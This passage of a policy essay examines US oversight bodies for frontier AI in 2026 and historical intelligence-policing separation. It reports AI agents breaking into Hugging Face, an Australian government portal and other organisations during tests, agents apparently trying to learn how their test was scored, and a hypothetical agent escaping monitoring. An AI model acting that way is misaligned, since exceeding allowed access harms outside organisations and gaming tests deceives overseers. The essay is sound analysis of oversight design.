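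The leaders put pressure on companies before the new system was in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. A government should want to hear about such incidents quickly, but a company that was still investigating one could not know when its silence would count as delayed notification, because the reporting protocols did not exist yet.

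### The intelligence director as chair

The administration publicly justifies the Force mainly by citing competition with foreign adversaries. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* quotes Clayton as saying that the president wanted a group to make sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first. He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", because a leading country can better deal with the dangers.

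This explains why an intelligence official should have a seat, since the agencies he oversees study those adversaries, but it does not explain very well why he should be the chair. Clayton's career may explain that better. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where his office handled espionage cases and threats to infrastructure. He therefore knows how companies report problems and how some of them avoid doing so. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reports that he was getting mostly positive reviews in Washington two weeks into the job.

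Clayton's qualifications will not help if he leaves and Trump gives the chair to the next intelligence director. Pulte, the housing official, was acting director as recently as June.

Having the director as chair brings practical benefits. If a developer reported a suspicious login from an engineer's account, Clayton's staff could compare it with secret reports on foreign hackers and tell the company whether it had found a spy. Congress created his office after the 2001 attacks, and placed the National Counterterrorism Center in it, so that agencies would combine information in this way.

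The same arrangement would bring companies' voluntary reports close to agencies that also collect information covertly and want to use the companies' models. A developer might reasonably ask whether its description of an unpatched flaw would go only to people trying to fix it. The problem could be worse for developers with many foreign staff and customers, who may be less willing to help an American intelligence chief than a civilian testing centre.

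The chair's main goal could also conflict with some of the advice he receives. Suppose the science advisers conclude that developers should delay training a certain kind of model until they can contain it. Clayton would have to weigh that advice against his view that falling behind is itself a serious danger. He might still accept it, but someone not responsible for winning the race would find it easier to do so.

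### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review reports that the Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General co-chair it, and that its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. The task force is the department's main point of contact with the Force.

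The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities and writes guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. It also stops offices from interfering with each other's investigations. For instance, it could ask prosecutors in California to delay charging a hacker if the National Security Division is secretly watching him to find out which government he works for.

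A coordinating office can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle a case. The National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement, but expects the notices to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

The notices could also make political interference easier. The task force has to advise on laws that promote AI innovation "without burdensome regulation", so its leaders may be reluctant to see prosecutors charge a leading developer. They would often know about such a case early, and they are in regular contact with a group that reports to the president's chief of staff. The memorandum does not appear to give the Force a say in individual cases, but a written ban on discussing cases with the Force's members would offer more protection than relying on restraint.

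### Whether agencies and companies would listen

An office without a budget or legal authority depends on other people's cooperation, which critics expect to end quickly. They could cite the Chief AI Officers Council, which the White House budget office convened in 2024, under Biden's AI order, to coordinate the government's own use of AI. Trump then revoked the order. In July 2025 his AI Action Plan named the council as the main forum for coordinating AI adoption, but MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator* found no current information about its status, functions or members.

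The Force has avoided this fate so far. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed the accord and agreed dates for carrying it out. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some of the commitments are loosely worded. For instance, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. The meeting shows that companies will attend and accept deadlines, which is more than many coordinating bodies achieve, but it does not yet show that they will meet those deadlines.

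Companies probably attend because the leaders of the Force can influence investigations and military contracts, and because the president listens to them. Other agencies have similar reasons to cooperate. But this authority depends on Trump's continued interest. If he lost interest, the four leaders would still have their main jobs to do, and an agency that disliked a decision could wait for the group to expire. Even a clear mandate from the president is not always enough. In June, officials restricted Anthropic's models largely outside the division of labour in his executive order.

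### Hearings, confirmation and disclosure

A coordinating office gets people to listen because it is close to the president, but that closeness can also shield it from scrutiny. Many White House advisers are appointed without a Senate vote, and presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest aides don't have to testify to Congress. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, does not cover White House bodies whose only job is to advise and assist the president. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court applied that exception to a group President Reagan had created to review regulations, made up largely of cabinet members.

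The Force resembles that group, so a journalist who asked for its minutes might well get nothing. A request for the FTC's own records would be more likely to succeed, though officials could withhold trade secrets. The risk study may also be more open than the rest of the Force's work, because the law on advisory committees generally requires the president's science advisers to hold public meetings. Their subgroups, however, can work in private.

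The critics' case is weaker on confirmation. The Senate confirmed all four leaders to their main jobs, and congressional committees can call them to testify. But senators approved them for different work. Clayton's confirmation hearing was on 15 July, more than two months before Trump announced the Force, so senators could not ask him there how he would run it.

Oversight of the group is also fragmented. The intelligence committees oversee Clayton and do much of their work in private, while Michael, Ferguson and Kupor each answer to a different set of committees. If Michael passed a report of a serious incident to Ferguson and nothing happened, each could tell his own committees that the other was responsible for the decision.

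Congress could fix much of this by creating a coordinating office by law, as it did for the National Cyber Director. The Senate would have to confirm the head specifically for that job, and the office would have its own small budget and publish an annual report. The law could also forbid the office's staff from intervening in individual investigations or model release decisions. Cairncross's role in silencing CAISI suggests that Senate confirmation alone would not be enough.

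The Force may become more permanent without a vote in Congress, because its charter lets the administration extend its work beyond February or transfer its functions to an agency. If Michael's reporting system went to CAISI, civilian testers would learn about accidents inside developers' laboratories, which they now hear about only if companies choose to tell them. If it went to Clayton's office or stayed with the Department of War, an intelligence or military body would become the main recipient of those reports.

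## The case for bodies independent of the government of the day

Intelligence agencies, CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force all answer to the president's appointees. In 2026 those appointees removed CAISI's head, stopped it from publishing its reviews and cut off a company's models within days. If leaders of the executive branch might abuse monitoring powers, some of those powers have to belong to a body they cannot direct.

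Suppose the White House delays a model's release because the developer refused a military contract, but cites a safety problem. CAISI's testers may know that the model passed, but they work for the people who ordered the delay. An evaluator whose job did not depend on the White House could publish the result, and could also report that a model from a company the White House favors had failed.

Supporters of independent oversight have four main designs to choose from.

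| Design | Who chooses its members | Who pays | What it can demand | Whom it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, such as the FTC | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, sometimes through fees on industry | Documents and testimony | Companies that break its rules or the law |
| Investigation board, such as the one for transport accidents | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Evidence and testimony | Nobody |
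| Private verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a list that the Commerce Department licenses | The developer | The developer's records, systems and staff | Nobody, but it can refer cases to attorneys general |
| Industry body, such as the one for American stockbrokers | Its own board and member companies | Member companies | Members' records | Members, under a public regulator's supervision |

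### A commission after Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, Congress usually made an agency independent by putting a commission in charge. The members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Such a commission for AI could write safety rules, demand documents and take developers to court. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two calls for a new agency. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency was in place to protect the public.

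On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. It held by six votes to three that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court found that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does this when it issues binding rules, judges cases itself or sues. An AI commission that could fine a developer would also be exercising executive power, so a president could probably dismiss a commissioner for refusing to pursue a company the president disliked.

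In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow, since the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. The dissenters in *Slaughter* reasonably asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. But a new AI commission would have no historical tradition, so Congress could hardly count on the Court to treat it the same way.

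Congress still has some weaker tools. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and a statute can require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to restrict a model. The president's allies would have to persuade at least one of the other two members before they could punish a company. But the president could dismiss those two, as Trump did at the FTC in 2025, and leave their seats empty. The commission could then restrict no model, however dangerous. The voting rule that guards against misuse of the commission would also let a president stop it from acting.

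### An investigation board without enforcement powers

An investigation board finds out why something went wrong and publishes its conclusions, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. It can subpoena evidence. Nobody may use its reports in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies and witnesses a little less afraid of it. The Transportation Department has to answer its recommendations but can reject them.

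Such a board can still put strong pressure on a company. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and two months later the NTSB's chair told a Senate hearing that Boeing had not supplied the names of workers who might have handled the panel. Boeing provided the names soon afterwards.

The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a regulator whose work it often had to criticise. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. The bill would repeat the NTSB's original arrangement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with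 no regulatory or enforcement authority. ExecutiveGov reports that a majority of the board would have to vote to open each investigation and that the board would publish its criteria for selecting cases. These rules would make it harder to single out an unpopular company's accidents for investigation.

CISA is a poor place to house the board. The president chooses its director, and in November Trump nominated the security chief of Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A director who disliked an investigation could deny the board staff. The board might also have to investigate CISA if an AI agent broke into a civilian government network.

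A new administration can quickly end this kind of arrangement. In 2022, for example, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacks. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the board a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A statute would have made the board harder to abolish, though the department could still have chosen different members.

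A rival bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a board more like the NTSB. The board would have five members with five-year terms, at most three of them from one party, and could subpoena witnesses, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. It would employ engineers and forensic specialists, and would also study near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings and that people could report near misses to it anonymously.

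It is unclear whether Congress could protect such members from dismissal after *Slaughter*. A board that only investigates and recommends seems to exercise less executive power than the FTC, but a subpoena is still a demand on a private party, and the Court declined to define the limits. The law already requires the president to have cause to remove a member of the NTSB, yet Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025.

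A more practical objection is that such a board would be too slow. In the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, said that "the timelines alone" would make it almost impossible. The NTSB often takes more than a year to report, and by then a developer may have replaced the model involved. But a late report would still be useful, because the developer could repeat many of the same mistakes with its next model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group wary of new AI regulation, told a House hearing in December that the recent AI hacks "trace back to human decisions". He said that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

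### Verifiers that the government licenses and developers hire

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give much of the monitoring to independent verification organisations. They would assess "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would hire a licensed verifier to judge continually whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally. The verifier could see unredacted records and systems and interview staff, and would have to disclose any important limits on its access.

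Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent that had escaped from a test. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot keep it from the department. By 15 March the developer must tell the verifier what it plans to do, and within a week of that reply the verifier must give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. By 31 March the developer must respond to the department and publish the report with any sensitive parts removed. If it ignores these duties, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

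If the verifier thinks a catastrophe may be imminent, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Developers would have more protection than Anthropic had in June.

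Private verifiers have an advantage after *Slaughter*, because the president cannot dismiss a private firm's staff. He could still influence them through licensing. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses verifiers, and the bill does not require the Senate to confirm the appointment. Officials could revoke a licence if technology had made a verifier's methods obsolete, and they could stretch that ground to remove a firm whose findings they disliked.

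State attorneys general provide some protection against a passive federal government. Those who opted in would receive verifiers' reports and could sue developers. They do not answer to the president, and voters elect most of them. But once the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the states would have to wait for that case to finish. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case to delay a stronger state case.

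The other doubt is about verifiers' financial incentives. The bill forbids developers to make payment for their annual compliance audits depend on the results, but it leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the under secretary. Even with a flat fee, a verifier could lose a dissatisfied client the next year. Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods and the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest. That threat would probably work against careless firms, but it is a weaker safeguard against rare disasters, since a verifier might be lenient for years before a disaster revealed it. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection may be needed to attract enough firms to the work, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

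Verifiers would also have to make a political judgement. The bill treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A private firm can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for, say, faster drug discovery. Congress could leave that decision to a public body and have verifiers check only whether developers had met that body's standard.

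Licensing verifiers lets Congress regulate a technology that changes faster than Congress can legislate. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their tests without waiting for Congress.

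After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and get a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill had 11 co-sponsors by November but was still in committee.

### Self-regulation and the White House accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes rules for them, inspects their records and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Under his proposal, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in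 the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Leicht suggests that some officials like the idea because they do not want to deal with every new AI risk themselves.

The president would not appoint such a body's staff, but he could still have some influence over it. Courts expect a public agency to supervise a private body that punishes people. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The president can now probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so he could put pressure on an AI version of FINRA through a supervisor like the SEC.

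Nguyen and colleagues, whose article the Council on Foreign Relations published, worry more about the industry's money. They compare developers that pay their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public members a majority on its board, but the interests of those members can change. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work into three parts and fund them separately:

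- Specifications, which define what counts as safe or tested, would take no industry money.
- Infrastructure, meaning the shared tools that evaluators use, could take money from developers.
- Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, working with groups that defend civil rights.

A developer that wanted a looser definition of dangerous help with making a virus could threaten to stop paying for the shared tools, but it would not be funding the people who write the definition. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie several years of funding to access, including access to models that companies use only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

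The separation is sensible, but the proposal is less clear about who would pay for the evaluations, where a bad result would harm a developer most. If the government paid, evaluators might depend on the administration instead of on developers, and RAND already gets much of its income from federal agencies. A fixed levy on developers would be safer, because neither they nor the White House could cut it after a bad result.

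The White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits, is a much weaker form of self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is not legally enforceable. If a company refused to show its auditor a document, nobody would have the power under the accord to demand it. The arrangement is also independent of neither industry nor government, because the companies hire the auditors and the officials following up on the accord also run the FTC and oversee the intelligence agencies. Its advantage is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days just to write the rules for verifiers.

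### Who discovered the 2026 incidents

A monitoring body is useful only if it learns about problems in time to act. Three cases from 2026, in which developers' models broke into other organisations' systems, show how long it can take to learn about a problem. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage give the dates for the Hugging Face attack, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives those for Anthropic. Johnson describes the Australian case, which involved a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare scheme.

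| Incident | When it happened | Who traced it to the developer's models | Who told outsiders, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, 3 days after the attack ended |
| OpenAI agents breach the Australian portal | June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, about 10 to 14 weeks after the breach |
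| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic told the public on 30 July, about 13 to 17 weeks after the earliest tests involved |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had sent its findings to a general government inbox. The table is incomplete. Johnson says Google and Meta models also carried out hacks in the second half of the year, and Britain's AI Security Institute had an incident during its own tests.

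No government agency discovered any of the three breaches in the table. In the Australian case, OpenAI took weeks or months to notice the breach and then at least ten days to tell the government. A reporting duty would shorten only the second delay. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would start once a developer had good reason to believe that a serious incident, such as a loss of control, had occurred. A Republican bill, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would allow seven days. If OpenAI had realised on 15 August what had happened, Commerce would have known by 18 August under the first bill and 22 August under the second, but US officials would still have had to tell the Australian government.

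An independent commission would have learned no sooner than Commerce did, because it would have relied on the same reports. An investigation board might have done better after the first case became public. In late July it could have subpoenaed OpenAI's records of earlier tests and perhaps found the June breach before the company did. It could also have asked the other developers to search their records.

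A resident verifier would have had the best chance of shortening the first delay, but only if it watched agents' activity from day to day. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment but allows six months between regular reports, so a verifier's effectiveness would depend heavily on what it did between them. Occasional visits would not be enough. METR's pilot study of companies' internal models covered February and March, but the tests in which Anthropic's models breached other organisations did not begin until April.

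The White House accord would probably have made little difference, because its auditors mainly check a company's controls. A body like FINRA could have required members to warn each other, which might have prompted them to examine similar tests. All four designs would also need a way to hear from victims. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially, although a victim might not know that an AI developer was responsible.

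Outside investigators did produce new findings once OpenAI gave them access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a report by Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the software scored their test, rather than to steal the answers. Both reports came out about six weeks after the attack, which weakens Bolton's objection that investigations take too long. But Johnson notes that developers control the scope, terms and timing of such work. An investigator with subpoena power could have stayed longer and decided for itself which records and witnesses to examine.

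### Capture by industry and capture by government

A regulator is captured when the companies it supervises gain influence over its decisions. A well-known recent example is the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. On the MAX, Boeing employees did much of the checking of a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information.

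The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers more independent of developers, because they would be separate companies. The verifier would report directly to Commerce, and the under secretary could order a further assessment to check its findings. But the FAA also delegated so much that it struggled to judge the work it received, and Commerce could easily have the same problem. If private evaluators became better than the government at testing models, as Leicht hopes, officials would be less able to recognise a bad assessment. Commerce would need enough experts of its own to repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

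Government can capture a body much faster than developers can. The Trump administration emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board with one decision and removed CAISI's new head in four days. The harm also depends on the captured body's powers. A verifier under a developer's influence may miss a dangerous model, while a commission under the president's influence may both miss a dangerous model if its developer is his friend and punish a developer that has done nothing wrong.

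There is a good case for giving the most independence to bodies that can inspect developers fully but cannot punish them. Congress could have Commerce assign verifiers to developers by lot and pay them from the levy, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. It could also have the verifiers' full reports sent to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that this official could not carry out the laws, because Congress had the power to remove him. But telling Congress that Commerce had ignored a verifier's warning would not require him to carry out any law.

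## Whether separating intelligence from policing prevents abuse

Structural separation means dividing functions among different bodies, as when inspectors can see everything but punish nobody. Governments' longest experience with it is in separating intelligence from policing. An agency that can both spy on people and arrest them can use what it learns to crush its critics, as the Gestapo did in Nazi Germany. The United States, Canada and Germany have each tried to keep the two jobs apart, with mixed results.

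### What American agencies did before 1975

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated decades of secret work by the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. According to its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the agencies had investigated many people they did not suspect of any crime, and had regularly collected information about Americans' politics and private lives that served no legitimate government purpose.

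| Programme | Agency | Years | What it did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | FBI | 1956–1971 | Disrupted and discredited political groups | 2,370 approved actions |
| CHAOS | CIA | 1967–1974 | Looked for foreign links to American protest | Files on about 7,200 Americans, and an index of 300,000 people and organisations |
| SHAMROCK | NSA and its military predecessors | 1945–1975 | Copied international telegrams | Millions of telegrams, of which analysts read about 150,000 a month near the end |
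| MINARET | NSA | 1967–1973, under that name from 1969 | Searched intercepted messages for named Americans | About 1,200 American names and 2,000 reports |

COINTELPRO was short for "counterintelligence program", which the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) called a misnomer because the FBI was conducting covert action against people at home. Its five targets were the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, Black activist groups and the New Left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people sacked. In 1969 they sent one to the leader of a Chicago street gang, falsely telling him that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, in the hope that he would retaliate.

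COINTELPRO is weaker evidence for separating intelligence from policing than it first appears. The FBI was both a police force and a domestic intelligence agency, but its agents mostly did not need their powers of arrest for the program. An intelligence agency with no police powers could also have sent the anonymous letters that the FBI used against its targets.

The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any role in internal security. But the White House wanted evidence that foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, and the CIA collected information on American activists to look for it. The CIA reported to Presidents Johnson and Nixon that it had found no significant foreign control, but they kept asking, and it continued to add to its files.

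### How the telegraph companies came to cooperate

SHAMROCK is the most useful of the four cases for thinking about AI developers, because private companies handed over the data voluntarily and secretly. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes how this happened.

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. On 18 August 1945, as the war was ending, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the three main telegraph companies for continued access to foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the arrangement illegal. The men then returned to ITT and suggested it would not want to be "the only non-cooperative company". ITT's president gave in, provided that the Attorney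 General approved, and RCA's president took much the same position.

The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. A 1934 law restricted what telegraph companies could disclose, and the wartime exception was about to end. The executives were willing to ignore their lawyers' advice if the Attorney General promised to protect them. The committee found no document showing that he made this promise in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

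In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that giving the government copies of international telegrams was essential and that it would not prosecute them for it, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office asked Congress to change the law. A Senate committee approved the amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative preferred to drop it rather than have senators debate it in public. The next defense secretary repeated the assurances in 1949. The Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked for them again.

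At first, government staff picked out the foreign messages by hand from paper tapes and microfilm. The NSA took over the work when President Truman created the agency in 1952. RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in the early 1960s. By 1964 the NSA could sort them by computer and easily pull out the telegrams of any American on one of its lists. The change in the companies' equipment let the NSA use a programme aimed at foreign governments to follow Americans, without requiring a new agreement.

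The NSA never told the companies what it was taking from the telegrams, and they never asked. Only a few people at each company knew about the arrangement, mostly mid-level managers who assumed it had been valid when it began. The Church Committee (1975) heard at a public session in November that the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, so these employees had little to check. In 1968 a Western Union vice president discovered an NSA microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When the company questioned the NSA courier, he said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement.

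Western Union stopped in 1972. The other two carried on until May 1975, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme. The NSA said SHAMROCK was ended because it no longer produced much useful intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. Both sides denied that the companies had ever received money or favours. The executives said they had acted out of patriotism.

The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 resembles SHAMROCK in some ways. AI developers give the government valuable access on terms the public cannot read, without a statute defining the arrangement, and they know that refusing could hurt them. But they give access to models, whereas the telegraph companies handed over their customers' private messages. The comparison would be much closer if a developer secretly let an agency search its users' conversations. A developer considering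 this should at least insist on a written limit to what the agency may extract and an end date, so that somebody has to review the terms.

### How agencies borrowed each other's powers

MINARET began in October 1967, when Army intelligence asked the NSA for signs of foreign influence on "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later described the request as unprecedented. Other agencies then sent the NSA names of people to look for. Of the roughly 1,200 American names, the FBI supplied about 950, the Secret Service about 180 and the CIA about 30.

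The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports based on these names. The Church Committee gives two periods for that figure, 1967 to 1973 and 1969 to 1973. The shorter one is probably right, because the NSA had destroyed its earlier material. The committee found no evidence in the reports of significant foreign support for the protesters.

NSA officials evidently knew this was not normal work. They left the agency's name and the usual serial numbers off the most sensitive reports, and from 1969 they left them off all the reports. They also asked some recipients to destroy the material or return it within two weeks, a request they did not make even for their most secret legitimate intelligence.

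The clearest example of one agency using another to get around a legal limit is a drug investigation. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to listen to calls from New York public telephones to a South American city. It decided that it could not legally tap the phones, so it asked the NSA to monitor the international lines instead. This was far more intrusive, because those lines carried calls from all over the United States. The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans, and the NSA produced about 1,900 reports on drug traffickers.

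The legal ban on police work by the CIA had not stopped CHAOS, but it had some effect on the drug monitoring. The CIA began helping with the monitoring in late 1972 and withdrew in February 1973, after deciding that the work was law enforcement. By then it had been breaking the ban for several months. The NSA was under no such ban, but the CIA's decision influenced it, and it stopped the monitoring in June.

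The committee blamed weak legal limits on the NSA and poor oversight. Congress had never passed a charter for the agency and barely supervised this work. The NSA operated under secret executive directives, and its general counsel maintained that no statute limited its interception of signals. The term "foreign intelligence" was so vague that officials could stretch it to cover American protesters. Until 1973, the NSA generally let the agencies that submitted names judge whether their own requests were proper.

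These agencies were all separate and had different jobs. That did little to protect the people on the lists, because any agency could ask another for help without needing outside approval.

### The remedies of 1976 to 1978

The inquiries badly damaged the FBI. The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of it fell from 84% to 37%, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The FBI dissolved its Domestic Intelligence Division, but it remained both a police force and an intelligence agency. Officials and Congress mainly limited the purposes for which agencies could spy.

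In 1976 President Ford issued an order restricting what the foreign intelligence agencies could do to Americans, and Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines for the FBI's domestic security work. Levi's guidelines based investigations on signs of violence and crime rather than on people's opinions. The FBI had more than 21,000 domestic security investigations open in mid-1973 and about 600 by the autumn of 1976. Most of that drop came before the guidelines took effect, so public exposure may have reduced the number as much as the rules did.

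In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the country. By then, both houses had set up permanent intelligence committees.

These reforms did not end the surveillance of lawful politics. Between 1983 and 1985 the FBI investigated a group that opposed American policy in El Salvador, and the investigation led to no charges. But no later inquiry has found the FBI running a campaign of sabotage on the scale of COINTELPRO. A combined agency can therefore behave much better if its rules and oversight improve, which weakens the case that separation is essential.

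### The wall between agents and prosecutors

The 1978 act created a new temptation for prosecutors to pass off weak criminal cases as intelligence matters. To tap an ordinary criminal suspect's phone, the FBI has to show a judge probable cause that someone is committing a particular crime. To tap a suspected foreign agent's phone, it has to show instead that he is working for a foreign power. The intelligence order can last 90 days rather than 30, and the target may never learn of it unless the government uses the results against him in court.

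In 1980 a federal appeals court tried to prevent this. In a case about surveillance that predated the act, it held that the government could spy without a warrant only if it was acting "primarily" for intelligence reasons. Other courts applied a similar test to the new act. The Justice Department began to follow it too during the 1980s, though agents still talked informally with prosecutors.

Justice Department officials became more cautious after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, in 1994. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took the FBI's wiretap applications to the surveillance court, worried that agents had consulted prosecutors so often that a judge might rule the wiretaps improper. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures for such consultations.

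On paper, these procedures applied when, for example, an FBI agent listening to a man he suspected of raising money for a terrorist group heard him discuss buying explosives.

1. The agent tells the Justice Department's Criminal Division, because the call suggests a serious crime.
2. Prosecutors may advise him on how to keep a future trial possible.
3. They may not direct or control the surveillance, for instance by telling him to keep the tap running until the man confesses to an old robbery.

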